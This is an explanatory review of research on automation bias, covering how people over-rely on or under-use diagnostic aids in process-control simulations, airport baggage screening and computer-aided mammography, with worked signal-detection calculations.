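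The aids helped as long as they were right. Students with an aid sent the correct repair order on the first try for nearly every fault, compared with about 91 per cent of faults for students without one. Aided students also kept the oxygen level steadier and reported a lower workload, and those with the most automated aid immediately got better at recording the carbon dioxide level on time. Skitka's students did not get this kind of relief from their aid.

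A correct diagnosis prevented a wrong repair on about 9 faults in 100, and a wrong diagnosis caused one on about 36 in 100. If those rates held, the aid would cause more wrong repairs than it prevented once it was wrong more than about one time in five. They probably wouldn't hold, because people who have seen an aid fail behave differently afterwards. This estimate also treats all wrong repairs as equally bad, which they would not be in a real plant.

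### Opening a reading without taking it in

The verification scores in this experiment were high. On average the aided students opened 93.5 per cent of the strictly necessary readings, and this did not decline over the three blocks. They opened fewer of the merely relevant readings over time, apparently because they had learned which ones they needed, which looks more like skill than complacency. They were least thorough when checking took the most work, completing 91.1 per cent of the steps for the hardest faults, compared with 97.6 per cent for the easiest.

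Yet 18 of these careful students accepted a diagnosis that the readings plainly contradicted. Seven had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The other 11 had, and their verification scores alone did not distinguish them from the students who caught the error.

Manzey and colleagues compared how long students spent on each reading. While the aid was right, the students who later caught its error and those who missed it took equally long. When it was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down, while the others kept their usual pace. If the others had noticed that the readings contradicted the aid and decided to trust it anyway, they would probably have hesitated at least a little. Manzey and colleagues concluded that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in. They compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in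 front of them because their attention is elsewhere.

A steady pace is indirect evidence of inattention, so the laboratory ran another experiment in which the simulation stopped as soon as the student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. The students immediately had to answer what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other. The researchers then compared the answers with the log. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes the experiment, and Manzey and colleagues report it again, with the same 88 students, as the second experiment in their 2012 paper.

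Only 11 of the 88 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. One had opened everything and reported the contradiction accurately but still accepted the diagnosis, and he could not give a clear reason.

Three of the four students who misreported said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. The fault that the aid wrongly named would have produced a standard flow, so they remembered the reading that the diagnosis had led them to expect. The pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire that never appeared made a similar mistake, but nobody could tell whether they had misread a display or never looked at it. The log partly answers that question for these three students, because it shows that each of them had the nitrogen flow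 open on the screen.

A log of clicks can't show where the students looked, and students who have to open the same readings at every alarm may start clicking through them out of habit. Alternatively, the students may have read the flow correctly, missed what it implied, and remembered it wrongly a minute later. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had opened, but that comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reading that exposes an error is easier to remember. Poor recall may therefore be as much a result of missing the contradiction as a sign of what caused the miss. The steady pace in the earlier experiment supports the same conclusion as the faulty recall, and I find the two together fairly convincing, though they come from 15 people.

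Only one of the 11 was a clear case of what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, since he knew of the contrary evidence. Most of the errors occurred because operators either skipped readings or opened them without paying attention to them. A rule that operators must open certain readings before confirming a diagnosis would have caught the six who skipped some, but it would not have helped the other five.

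### One early failure

The experiment also tested how experience with the aid affected the same 88 students, all of whom used the most automated aid. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, some students then saw five correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and others saw 20. The table shows how many followed the critical wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
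|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One early failure cut the errors to about a quarter, a significant difference, but the length of the run of correct diagnoses had no significant effect. Reichenbach and colleagues had expected a spiral in which each correct diagnosis raises trust, higher trust leads to less checking, and less checking has no bad consequences because the aid keeps being right. Among students without an early failure, there were six errors after five correct diagnoses and three after 20. These numbers are too small to show that long runs protect people, but they don't support the spiral either.

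The students' trust did follow the expected course. In the two groups that worked for the full two hours, students rated the aid before each half-hour block and again at the end. In the group with no early failure, ratings rose over the first three blocks, then dropped sharply when the aid went wrong. In the group with an early failure, ratings fell at once and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, and even then they stayed below the other group's.

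Students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings over the whole session, against 92.0 per cent for the others, and the gap did not narrow significantly as their trust in the aid returned. Asking operators how much they trust an aid is therefore a poor substitute for looking at which readings they open.

A five-percentage-point increase in checking also seems small to have caused such a large drop in errors. Part of the explanation may be that the few readings the other students skipped were sometimes the decisive ones. The early failure may also have made students pay more attention to the readings they would have opened anyway, which a count of clicks cannot measure.

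### Three rates from one simulation

Three experiments in the same laboratory, with the same kind of participants and nearly the same task, produced very different rates of commission errors.

| Experiment | Met a wrong diagnosis for the first time | Followed it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 | 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues, three kinds of aid | 42 | 18 | 43% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, students without an early failure | 44 | 9 | 20% |

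Chance could account for some of the difference between experiments. Students with the most automated aid followed the wrong diagnosis in 5 of 14 cases in one experiment and 9 of 44 in another, and samples this small can easily differ by that much. Some planted errors may also have been harder to spot than others. In the experiment with the highest rate, the wrong diagnosis came after 100 minutes of work and two missed alarms, and the students had been checking less from the start. None of the experiments was designed to separate these causes, so there is no single rate at which people in process control accept wrong diagnoses.

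Each student received only one critical wrong diagnosis because the aim was to study first failures. Someone who has caught an aid in an error is no longer naive, so a second planted error would test a different state of mind. Each student therefore contributes a single yes or no, and the data don't show whether a student who followed the wrong diagnosis would usually do so or had a momentary lapse.

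The participants were engineering students, paid between 40 and 70 euros, who had a day or two of experience with the system. Manzey and colleagues consider them fairly similar to the people who end up in control rooms, and their training was thorough enough for them to diagnose most faults unaided. Real operators know their plant far better and would be held responsible for a mistake, which might make them check more. But they have also spent years with alarms and automated functions that usually work, and they have colleagues in the room who may or may not have checked already, which might make them check less. Operators' error rates could therefore be higher or lower than the students'.

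Having to click on each reading also makes checking take more effort than it would on a panel that always shows the main values. An operator at such a panel might notice a contradiction at a glance, but might also stop looking at the panel, and without clicks there would be no record of that.

These sessions lasted from half an hour to a little over three hours. Manzey and colleagues say that reliance on an aid normally develops over months and years, and that they can't tell how compressing it into an afternoon affected their results. The benefit of an early failure lasted for the two hours in which they measured it, but a control-room operator may work for years between wrong diagnoses.

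## Luggage screening: how an aid's alarms and silence change what screeners find

An airport screener who doubts an alarm can check only the X-ray image that triggered it, whereas an operator in the AutoCAMS simulation could open a reading that showed whether a diagnosis was correct. Screeners also make different errors from the engineering students. They dismiss many correct alarms, miss bombs that the aid doesn't flag, and sometimes overlook a knife when the aid has marked another part of the bag.

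### Alarms at the checkpoint

X-rays pass through a material more or less easily depending on its density and whether it is metallic or organic. Scanners show these differences as colours, and screeners identify objects by colour and shape. Explosives detection systems use the same information, according to *Artificial intelligence for more efficient airport security checks*, from FHNW, a Swiss university of applied sciences. These systems put a red frame on the screener's display around any area that might contain explosives, but they do not look for guns or knives.

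Screeners look for all three kinds of threat. Bombs in luggage are usually improvised explosive devices, which consist of an explosive charge, a detonator, a trigger and a power source joined by wires. Screeners learn to recognise these parts. A bare explosive lacks the other parts, which somebody could add after the checkpoint, and often looks like a harmless lump of organic matter.

Many airports use machines that show each bag from two angles. Their detection systems mark 75 to 90 per cent of explosives and raise a false alarm on 6 to 20 per cent of bags. Newer computed tomography scanners produce a three-dimensional image and raise fewer false alarms.

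When a frame appears under on-screen alarm resolution, the screener decides whether the bag needs a second search, in which a colleague swabs it for traces of explosive or opens it. Under automated decision, every bag with an alarm goes to the second search. The screener can't overrule the system, but still inspects the image for guns, knives and bombs that raised no alarm. Most countries use automated decision, according to issue 25 (2021) of *Science & Security*, the newsletter of CASRA, a research centre in Zurich. Countries that let screeners judge alarms do so mainly to avoid searching too many harmless bags.

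### Sensitivity and threshold

An aid can find more bombs because it is better at telling them from harmless objects, or merely because it alarms more often. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It treats the aid as if it gave each bag a suspicion score and alarmed when the score passed a threshold. The scores of harmless bags form one bell curve, and those of bags with bombs form another with a higher average.

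If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, the two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 per cent gives 0, higher rates give positive values, and lower rates give negative ones. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the curve for bags with bombs and the curve for harmless bags, so it is 0 for an aid that can't tell them apart. The threshold's position is c, which is 0 when the aid's miss rate equals its false-alarm rate and positive when the aid alarms less readily.

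Take an aid with a hit rate of 75 per cent and a false alarm rate of 7 per cent. Here z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.07) is −1.476, so

d′ = 0.674 + 1.476 = 2.15

c = −(0.674 − 1.476) / 2 = 0.40

Lowering the threshold would catch more bombs and stop more harmless bags. It would reduce c but leave d′ unchanged.

The formula for d′ assumes that both curves are equally wide, which does not seem to hold for human screeners. Sterchi (2019), in *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage*, compared three measures and found that a variant called dₐ described screeners' performance best:

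dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

The slope s is the width of the curve for harmless images divided by the width of the curve for images with threats. If s is 1, dₐ equals d′. For screeners it was about 0.6, so images with threats varied more than harmless ones. As a result, d′ can differ between two groups of screeners who are equally skilled but differ in how readily they stop a bag.

### One bomb in 10,000 bags

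If one bag in 10,000 contained a bomb (the true figure is probably much lower), the aid with 75 per cent hits and 7 per cent false alarms would produce these results on average.

| | Bags with a bomb | Harmless bags | All bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.75 | 700 | about 701 |
| No alarm | 0.25 | 9,299 | about 9,299 |
| Total | 1 | 9,999 | 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in 930 would be true, and about one in 37,000 bags without an alarm would contain a bomb. The aid is still useful, since an alarm makes a bomb more than ten times as likely as it was before, but the chance remains tiny because bombs are so rare. Even if an aid caught 90 per cent of bombs and raised false alarms on only 1 per cent of harmless bags, only about one alarm in 110 would be true.

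Airports artificially raise the prevalence of threats. Software projects stored images of weapons and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags, and inspectors send test items through the checkpoint. As a result, about 1 or 2 per cent of the images screeners see contain real or simulated explosives, according to CASRA. At that prevalence, between 10 and 18 per cent of the same aid's alarms would be true. A screener would therefore learn from experience that most alarms are false and that bags without an alarm almost never contain a bomb.

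### Alarms that screeners dismiss

In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger gave each of 122 airport screeners one of three simulated aids. The first resembled the systems then in use. The second had a higher threshold, so it raised fewer false alarms. The third imitated a system that airports switch on for only a quarter of bags. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the hit and false alarm rates.

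| Aid | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Alarms that were true | Alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in use | 86% | 20% | 1.92 | −0.12 | about 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 | about 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.84 | 1.23 | about 30% | 32% |

Screeners followed alarms about as often as the alarms were true, regardless of the aid's sensitivity (d′). They complied at very different rates with the two aids that had almost the same d′. In their 2019 conference talk, *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger suggested that screeners use probability matching, which means following about 30 per cent of alarms when 30 per cent of them are true.

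The match between the two columns is not enough to show this, because a perfect screener, who followed every true alarm and dismissed every false one, would also follow as many alarms as were true. The screeners followed true alarms more often than false ones, so they were not choosing at random, but they were far from perfect. With the aid that resembled those in use, they dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. They would have found more bare explosives by sending every marked bag to be searched.

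Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to alarms after many false ones. It was weaker for complete bombs, probably because screeners could recognise the parts themselves. They found 79 to 88 per cent of complete bombs with each of the three aids, even though one aid marked only 21 per cent of them. Dismissing alarms also had an advantage. Screeners cleared most of the false ones, so they stopped about as many harmless bags with the aid that had a false alarm rate of 20 per cent as with the aids that had a rate of 5 per cent.

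The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, warns of the opposite problem. Its *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* says that people tend to accept what algorithms recommend, which can increase complacency. This warning fits the pilots who shut down a healthy engine better than it fits screeners judging alarms on bare explosives.

### Bombs inside laptops

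*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, also spelled Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) studied a harder task, in which all the prohibited items were inside electronic devices such as notebooks, speakerphones and water kettles. The researchers tested 100 screeners at an international airport and analysed data from 98. One group saw the devices in separate trays without an aid, another saw them in separate trays with an aid, and a third saw them inside bags with an aid.

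Each screener judged 384 images, of which 16 contained a bomb. The aid marked 12 of the bombs and raised 34 false alarms, so about a quarter of its alarms were true. When the images showed trays, screeners dismissed 42 per cent of the true alarms and 87 per cent of the false ones. When they showed bags, screeners dismissed 54 per cent of the true alarms and 92 per cent of the false ones.

These figures allow an estimate of what would have happened if every marked bag had gone to a second search, assuming that the search always finds the bomb and that screeners judge the unmarked images as they did in the experiment.

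| Devices | Who judges the alarms | Bombs found | Harmless images sent to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| In trays | Screener | 54% | 9% |
| In trays | Nobody, all go to search | 85% | 18% |
| In bags | Screener | 39% | 4% |
| In bags | Nobody, all go to search | 80% | 13% |

Screeners in the tray condition look even worse when compared with the aid alone. The aid marked 75 per cent of the bombs and about 10 per cent of the harmless images. Screeners who had its advice stopped almost as many harmless images, but their detection rate for bombs was 21 percentage points lower. They also had to look for guns and knives, which would account for some of their false alarms. Even so, they would have found more bombs by following every alarm.

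Automated decision also gave the best detection in an earlier comparison, with slightly more false alarms. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested screeners at two international airports with no aid, with on-screen resolution, and with automated decision. Screeners with less than a year of experience found more bombs and more bare explosives with the aid. Experienced screeners already found complete bombs well and improved only on bare explosives. Sterchi reports that detection of bare explosives improved only when screeners could not overrule the alarm.

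The extra searches take time. Sterchi's simulations of a checkpoint showed that fewer passengers get through in a given period as the aid's false alarm rate rises. Other simulations suggested that airports could search the 5 per cent of bags marked by a low-alarm system without extra staff, but the figures in the table above imply that 13 or 18 per cent of bags would be marked. The case for automated decision therefore depends partly on scanners that raise fewer false alarms.

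### Bombs that raise no alarm

In the same experiment, when the aid missed a bomb, screeners also missed it 60 per cent of the time if it was in a tray and 82 per cent of the time if it was in a bag. Huegli and colleagues attribute these omission errors to over-reliance on the aid, but the design does not show how many of them the aid caused.

The aided tray group found about 54 per cent of the bombs and unaided screeners found fewer, so unaided screeners missed more than 46 per cent. If the unmarked bombs were about as hard to see as the rest, the aid can account for at most 14 of the 60 percentage points. There was no unaided group for devices inside bags, so the figure of 82 per cent may only reflect how difficult the images were. Each screener also saw only four unmarked bombs.

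The researchers measured reliance as the share of unmarked images that the screener passed as harmless, which adds to the problem. A screener who can't see a bomb inside a laptop passes the bag with or without an aid, but this counts as reliance when the aid leaves the image unmarked. The same difficulty lowers compliance, because the screener doesn't recognise the bomb when the aid frames it either.

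Both changes could come from one shift towards passing bags, and the false alarm rates support this. Screeners stopped about 9 per cent of harmless images when devices were in trays and about 4 per cent when they were in bags. The groups differed clearly in how readily they stopped a bag, but only slightly in how well they could tell bombs from harmless devices, and the direction of that slight difference depends on the measure. Screeners who saw devices in bags did slightly better by d′ (1.5 against 1.4) and slightly worse by dₐ with a slope of 0.6 (0.98 against 1.06).

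Relying on the absence of an alarm may even be sensible, since only four of the 338 images without one contained a bomb. Huegli and colleagues call the screeners' reliance rational, although it leads to misses when the aid fails.

### Using an aid too little

The term "automation bias" suggests that people give an aid too much weight, but the dismissed alarms show that they can also give it too little. Signal detection theory provides a standard for measuring how much performance they lose.

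Suppose that a screener has a d′ of 1.5, the aid has a d′ of 2.15, and they make their errors independently. Somebody who combined the two sources perfectly, weighing how strong the evidence was in each, would reach

√(1.5² + 2.15²) = 2.62

A screener could get 2.15 by copying the aid every time, so a screener who gets less than that would do better by not looking at the image, at least on targets the aid can detect. The ideal of 2.62 is hard to reach because it requires the aid to show how strong its evidence is, and a red frame shows only that the score passed a threshold. Images that are difficult for people also tend to be difficult for aids, which reduces the benefit of combining the two.

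In *Benchmarking aided decision making in a signal detection task* (2017), Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley asked participants to judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with advice that was right 93 per cent of the time. Participants did much worse than an ideal combination of their own judgement and the advice would have done. In *No effect of cue format on automation dependence in an aided signal detection task* (2019), the same researchers varied how the aid presented its advice, but this did not solve the problem. Judging dots involves none of the responsibility of working at a checkpoint, so under-use of the advice can't be due only to screeners' professional pride or their irritation with false alarms.

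People sometimes under-use an aid because it makes obvious mistakes. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that when an aid failed on targets that participants could easily spot, participants trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult targets, where they needed it most. An explosives detector may well make such mistakes, because a block of cheese can be as dense as an explosive, but any screener can see that it is cheese.

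### Frames in the wrong place

A false alarm on a harmless bag wastes time. A miscue is a frame around a harmless object in a bag that also contains a knife, and it may draw the screener's attention away from the knife. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with 112 professional screeners at one airport. They excluded seven for unusually low detection rates and six for incomplete data, leaving 99.

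After 66 practice images with feedback, each screener had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 534 images. Of these, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. To stop a bag, the screener had to click on the suspicious object. All three groups had an aid that marked 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms, but the groups differed in where the wrong alarms fell.

| Group | Wrong alarms on harmless bags | Wrong alarms on bags with a gun | Wrong alarms on bags with a knife |
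|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The screeners knew the aid's hit and false alarm rates. They also knew that a frame could appear in one part of a bag when a gun or knife was in another part, but not how often this would happen.

Screeners in both groups with miscues missed more knives than those who had only false alarms, by about 8 percentage points. The difference was significant for each group (p = 0.04 and 0.02), and the two groups did not differ from each other. The results for guns, which are easier to see, were less clear. Only the group with both miscues and false alarms found significantly fewer guns than the group with false alarms only.

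The three groups found 93, 92 and 90 per cent of the bombs, which was not a significant difference. They also did not differ significantly in how many harmless bags they stopped, how long they took, or how much they said they trusted the aid. Average trust was only about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The 8-point drop is an average over all the knives, with and without a misplaced frame. In the group with miscues only, half of the knife images had a misplaced frame. If the whole loss occurred on those images, detection there fell by about 16 points. In the group with both kinds of error, only a quarter of the knife images had a misplaced frame, so a similar overall loss would mean a drop of about 32 points on those. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because, when every wrong alarm is a miscue, screeners can learn to look for something else as soon as a frame turns out to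 be wrong. In the mixed group, only half of the wrong alarms were miscues, so a wrong frame was a weaker hint that the bag held something else.

The experiment had no unaided group. It compared one kind of wrong alarm with another, so it can't show whether screeners would have found more knives without the aid. Misplaced frames would also be rarer at an airport. If the aid raised a false alarm on 7 per cent of bags with a knife, and the extra misses all came from those bags, screeners would miss only 1 or 2 more knives in 100. Huegli and colleagues expect a larger effect at real checkpoints because screeners miss more when threats are rare, with or without an aid. The experiment did not vary how often threats appeared, so it didn't test this.

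The scoring may also overstate the danger. Clicking on the framed object but not the knife counted as a miss, but an airport would have sent that bag to a second search, where somebody might have found the knife. The dangerous case is when the screener decides the framed object is harmless and then passes the bag.

Screeners may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame. Radiologists are similarly more likely to overlook an abnormality after finding another, and misplaced marks on mammograms can distract them too. But if screeners had stopped early, they should have answered sooner, and response times did not differ between groups. The time spent on the frame could have cancelled out the time saved, but only a record of their eye movements would show whether it did.

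The losses were much larger in an earlier experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005), as described by Huegli and colleagues. Students looked for knives in greyscale X-ray images with an aid that marked possible knives. Correct marks helped, especially if the aid was reliable, but students missed most of the knives when the mark was in the wrong place. The professionals may have lost less because they were trained and saw colour images, which make objects easier to tell apart. Another possible reason is that the students' aid was supposed to find knives, so a misplaced mark was wrong advice about their target. The screeners' aid was designed to detect only explosives, so they had to find knives themselves whatever it marked.

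### Whether the screeners were complacent

Screeners in the 2025 experiment followed correct alarms far more often than wrong ones. They followed wrong alarms least in the group where every wrong alarm was a miscue. Huegli and colleagues take this as evidence that the screeners were actively judging the alarms and were not complacent. The researchers add that nobody can become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct.

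This argument applies to alarms but much less to the rest of the image. Screeners can judge every frame carefully and still search less thoroughly outside it, and the missed knives suggest that some did. Their low compliance with miscues is also ambiguous. A screener who spots a gun clicks on the gun instead of the frame, which counts as not following the alarm even if the screener never considered whether the frame was wrong.

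Complacency would be more likely where the aid is nearly always right, as it was when it gave no alarm. Of the 454 images without an alarm, 438 contained no bomb. Even if the screeners had found all 48 marked bombs, they would still have needed to find between 60 and 72 per cent of the unmarked ones to reach their overall hit rates, so they can't have treated the absence of an alarm as proof that a bag held no bomb. But there was no unaided group, so nobody can say whether they searched as thoroughly as they would have alone.

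*Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening* (Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi, 2025) reports that airports are increasingly introducing newer systems that use AI to mark guns and knives as well as explosives. Screeners using these systems are in a position more like that of Goh's students, because they could take a missing frame as a sign that the bag contains no knife. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment that measures how long screeners look at threats with and without such a system. In June 2025 the researchers were still analysing the data.

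## Mammography: cancers missed when the software does not mark them

Airport screeners see the image and the detection system's frame together, but radiologists who used computer-aided detection (CAD) were supposed to read the mammogram before looking at the software's marks. In several experiments, readers still found fewer of the cancers that the software had not marked, although searching the whole film first should in principle prevent omission errors.

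### Marks and unmarked films

A screening mammogram usually consists of four images, two of each breast. A reader examines them and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In Britain, readers include radiologists, specially trained radiographers and breast clinicians.

CAD software analyses a digital copy of the film and marks places that look like a mass or a calcification, a speck of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. The reader judges what each marked feature is. Most of the British studies used the R2 ImageChecker, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1998. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on the risks and benefits of such tools, reports that the system marked up to 90 per cent of cancers but also placed about two marks on an average case, most of them false.

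The FDA required readers to first view the image without the software's marks, as *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) notes. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, explains that this order lets radiologists complete their habitual search, whereas marks shown from the start may change how they search. The ImageChecker's label also warned users not to dismiss a suspicious finding because the device had not marked it.

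Readers still have good reason to take the absence of marks into account. Suppose that 86 of 10,000 women have cancer, roughly the British rate, and that the software leaves 10 per cent of the films with cancer and 30 per cent of the others unmarked. About 0.3 per cent of the women with unmarked films would then have cancer, compared with 0.86 per cent of all the women.

| | Films with cancer | Films without cancer | Chance of cancer |
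|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mark | 77 | 6,940 | 1 in 91 |
| No mark | 9 | 2,974 | 1 in 347 |
| All films | 86 | 9,914 | 1 in 116 |

A mark barely changes the chance of cancer, but the absence of marks cuts it to a third of what it was. A reader who notices something doubtful on an unmarked film may therefore feel reassured, even though the software is meant only to point out what the reader has overlooked. Alberdi and colleagues cite observations of readers doing this, and of one reader who would probably recall a marked case but would probably not have recalled it without the mark.

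They also suggest that the software may affect decisions more subtly. Readers who know that the marks are coming may be less inclined to recall a doubtful case on their first reading, because they expect the software to settle the matter. If it then places no mark, they pass the case, having followed the prescribed order exactly and never changed their minds.

### Twenty readers with the software and nineteen without

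Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied how often readers go wrong when the software misses a cancer. They assembled 60 cases, 30 with cancer, and deliberately included many that the ImageChecker software had got wrong. Twenty readers judged all the cases with the software's marks. These readers recalled 52 per cent of the cancers, compared with 76 per cent in an earlier trial, so the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same films without the marks.

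| What the software did with the cancer | Cancers | Recalled without the software | Recalled with the software | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly | 10 | 90% | 81% | −9 |
| Placed marks only elsewhere | 11 | 66% | 53% | −13 |
| Placed no mark | 9 | 46% | 21% | −25 |

The differences for the two groups of missed cancers were statistically significant and consistent with omission errors. The unmarked cancers were evidently hard to see, since even unaided readers missed more than half of them.

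The two groups contained different readers, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Twelve of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 unaided readers. The researchers considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, but they could not rule out that one group was more inclined to recall women. They also added the unaided group only because the aided group's result was surprisingly low. If that result was low partly by chance, a second group would probably have done better with or without the software.

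The top row of the table suggests such a difference. Aided readers recalled fewer of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, which over-reliance on the marks can't explain. That gap was not significant, but if it reflects a general difference between the groups, subtracting it would leave an effect of about 16 points for unmarked cancers and 4 for those with misplaced marks. This correction is rough because the size of the group difference may differ between easy and hard cancers.

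On films without any mark, aided readers also recalled fewer of the women without cancer, 6 per cent compared with 12 per cent for unaided readers. By the measures used for luggage screeners, sensitivity (d′) on these films was 0.75 for aided readers and 1.07 for unaided readers, and the threshold for recall (c) was 1.18 and 0.64 respectively. Most of the difference was therefore a greater reluctance to recall among aided readers. They may have noticed something and dismissed it because there was no mark, or they may have been more reluctant from the start.

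Six experienced readers re-examined the films, knowing where each cancer was, and from their comments the researchers classed six cancers as probably undetectable. When these were excluded, readers using the software recalled 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54 per cent. The difference was still significant, but only five unmarked cancers were left.

The aided readers also had reason to expect few cancers among the unmarked cases, because all of them had taken part in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers and six to eleven unmarked normal cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The researchers did not announce the change, and four of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire thought that the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. The experiment therefore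 shows what can happen when software becomes less reliable without its users knowing, and it probably overstates the losses with software that performs as expected.

### The same readers with and without marks

Alberdi and colleagues' handbook chapter describes two other studies, which avoided the problem of comparing different groups by having the same people read with and without marks. Zheng and colleagues (2004) showed seven radiologists mammograms in five versions, one without marks and four in which the experimenters varied how many cancers the software missed and how many false marks it placed. Less accurate marking made the radiologists miss more cancers in unmarked areas. Taplin and colleagues (2006) had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice. With the software, the radiologists found more of the visible cancers that it marked and fewer of those that it did not.

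The earlier British trial also used this design. Its 50 readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them with cancer, once with the ImageChecker and once without it, at least a week apart and in random order. On average, the software had no significant effect on how many women with cancer or how many healthy women the readers recalled.

To explain that average, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, re-examined the paper forms on which readers had marked each suspicious area. They focused on 45 cancer cases that at least one reader had failed to recall. An expert radiologist had identified 82 cancerous areas on the films from these cases, and the software had correctly marked 48 of them.

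| Area on the film | Change in readers who marked the area at all (points) | Change in readers who judged it suspicious (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked by the software | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Cancer, not correctly marked | −4.7 | −3.7 |
| Harmless area, marked by the software | +12.3 | +4.9 |

With the software, readers marked more of the cancers that it marked and fewer of the rest. These two changes nearly cancelled out, and across all 82 cancerous areas readers marked 1 percentage point fewer, which was not a significant difference.

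The figure of 12.3 is in percentage points, because Alberdi and colleagues subtracted one frequency from another. If 20 per cent of readers had marked a harmless area without the software, a rise of 12.3 points would bring that to 32.3 per cent, whereas a relative increase of 12.3 per cent would bring it only to about 22.5 per cent. The 12.3 points also include areas that readers noted but did not find very suspicious. The rise of 4.9 points is a better measure of false findings that could lead to a recall. All these harmless areas were on films that also contained a cancer, so neither figure shows how many more healthy women readers would recall.

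The effect on unmarked cancers is much smaller than the 25 points in the 2004 experiment. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one is based on areas and the other on women, and the 2004 films were chosen to be difficult for the software. But the smaller figure comes from comparing the same readers with and without the marks, so it is the safer estimate of the marks' effect.

Counting recalled women can also hide whether the reader saw the cancer. In 13.5 per cent of the recalls in the reanalysis, with or without the software, the reader had marked a harmless area as the reason and missed the cancer. In the 2004 experiment, six unaided readers recalled one woman with cancer and four recalled another, but no aided reader recalled either. At least two of the experienced judges could not see these cancers even with a magnifying glass, so the unaided readers may have recalled the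 women because of something else on the film.

### Which readers the software helped and hindered

The averages could also conceal differences between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, used the same trial to look for them. They measured each reader's ability to discriminate as

discriminating ability = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy women recalled

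A reader who recalled everyone, or recalled at random, would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. The actual readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76 without the software. A cancer's difficulty was the share of readers who missed it without the software.

The researchers then fitted two statistical models, one for reading with the software and one for reading without it. Each estimated the probability that a reader of ability s would recall a cancer of difficulty d. The effect of the software is the difference between the two estimates:

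impact(d, s) = p with software(d, s) − p without software(d, s)

The estimates suggested that the software helped most readers with the easier cancers and hindered the best readers with the harder ones. After seeing this pattern, the researchers chose cutoffs of 0.65 for ability and 0.5 for difficulty, then checked the result against the raw data. With the software, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easy cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7).

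The loss involves few decisions, although in percentage points it is far larger than the gain. Without the software, the six best readers made 89 recorded decisions on difficult cancers and recalled 36, or 40 per cent. Their drop of 14.5 points with the software is about 13 decisions, while the other readers' rise of 1.6 points across nearly 2,000 decisions is about 32. With the software, the best readers did about as well on difficult cancers as the others did without it (29 per cent).

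A similar drop could occur without the software. The researchers identified the best readers by their scores in the unaided session, and some of those readers will have scored well partly by luck. Their scores would tend to fall in another session whatever the conditions, an effect known as regression to the mean. Povyakalo and colleagues considered this unlikely to matter much, because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they recalled. But the p-value was 0.08, so this is weak evidence that the effect was small.

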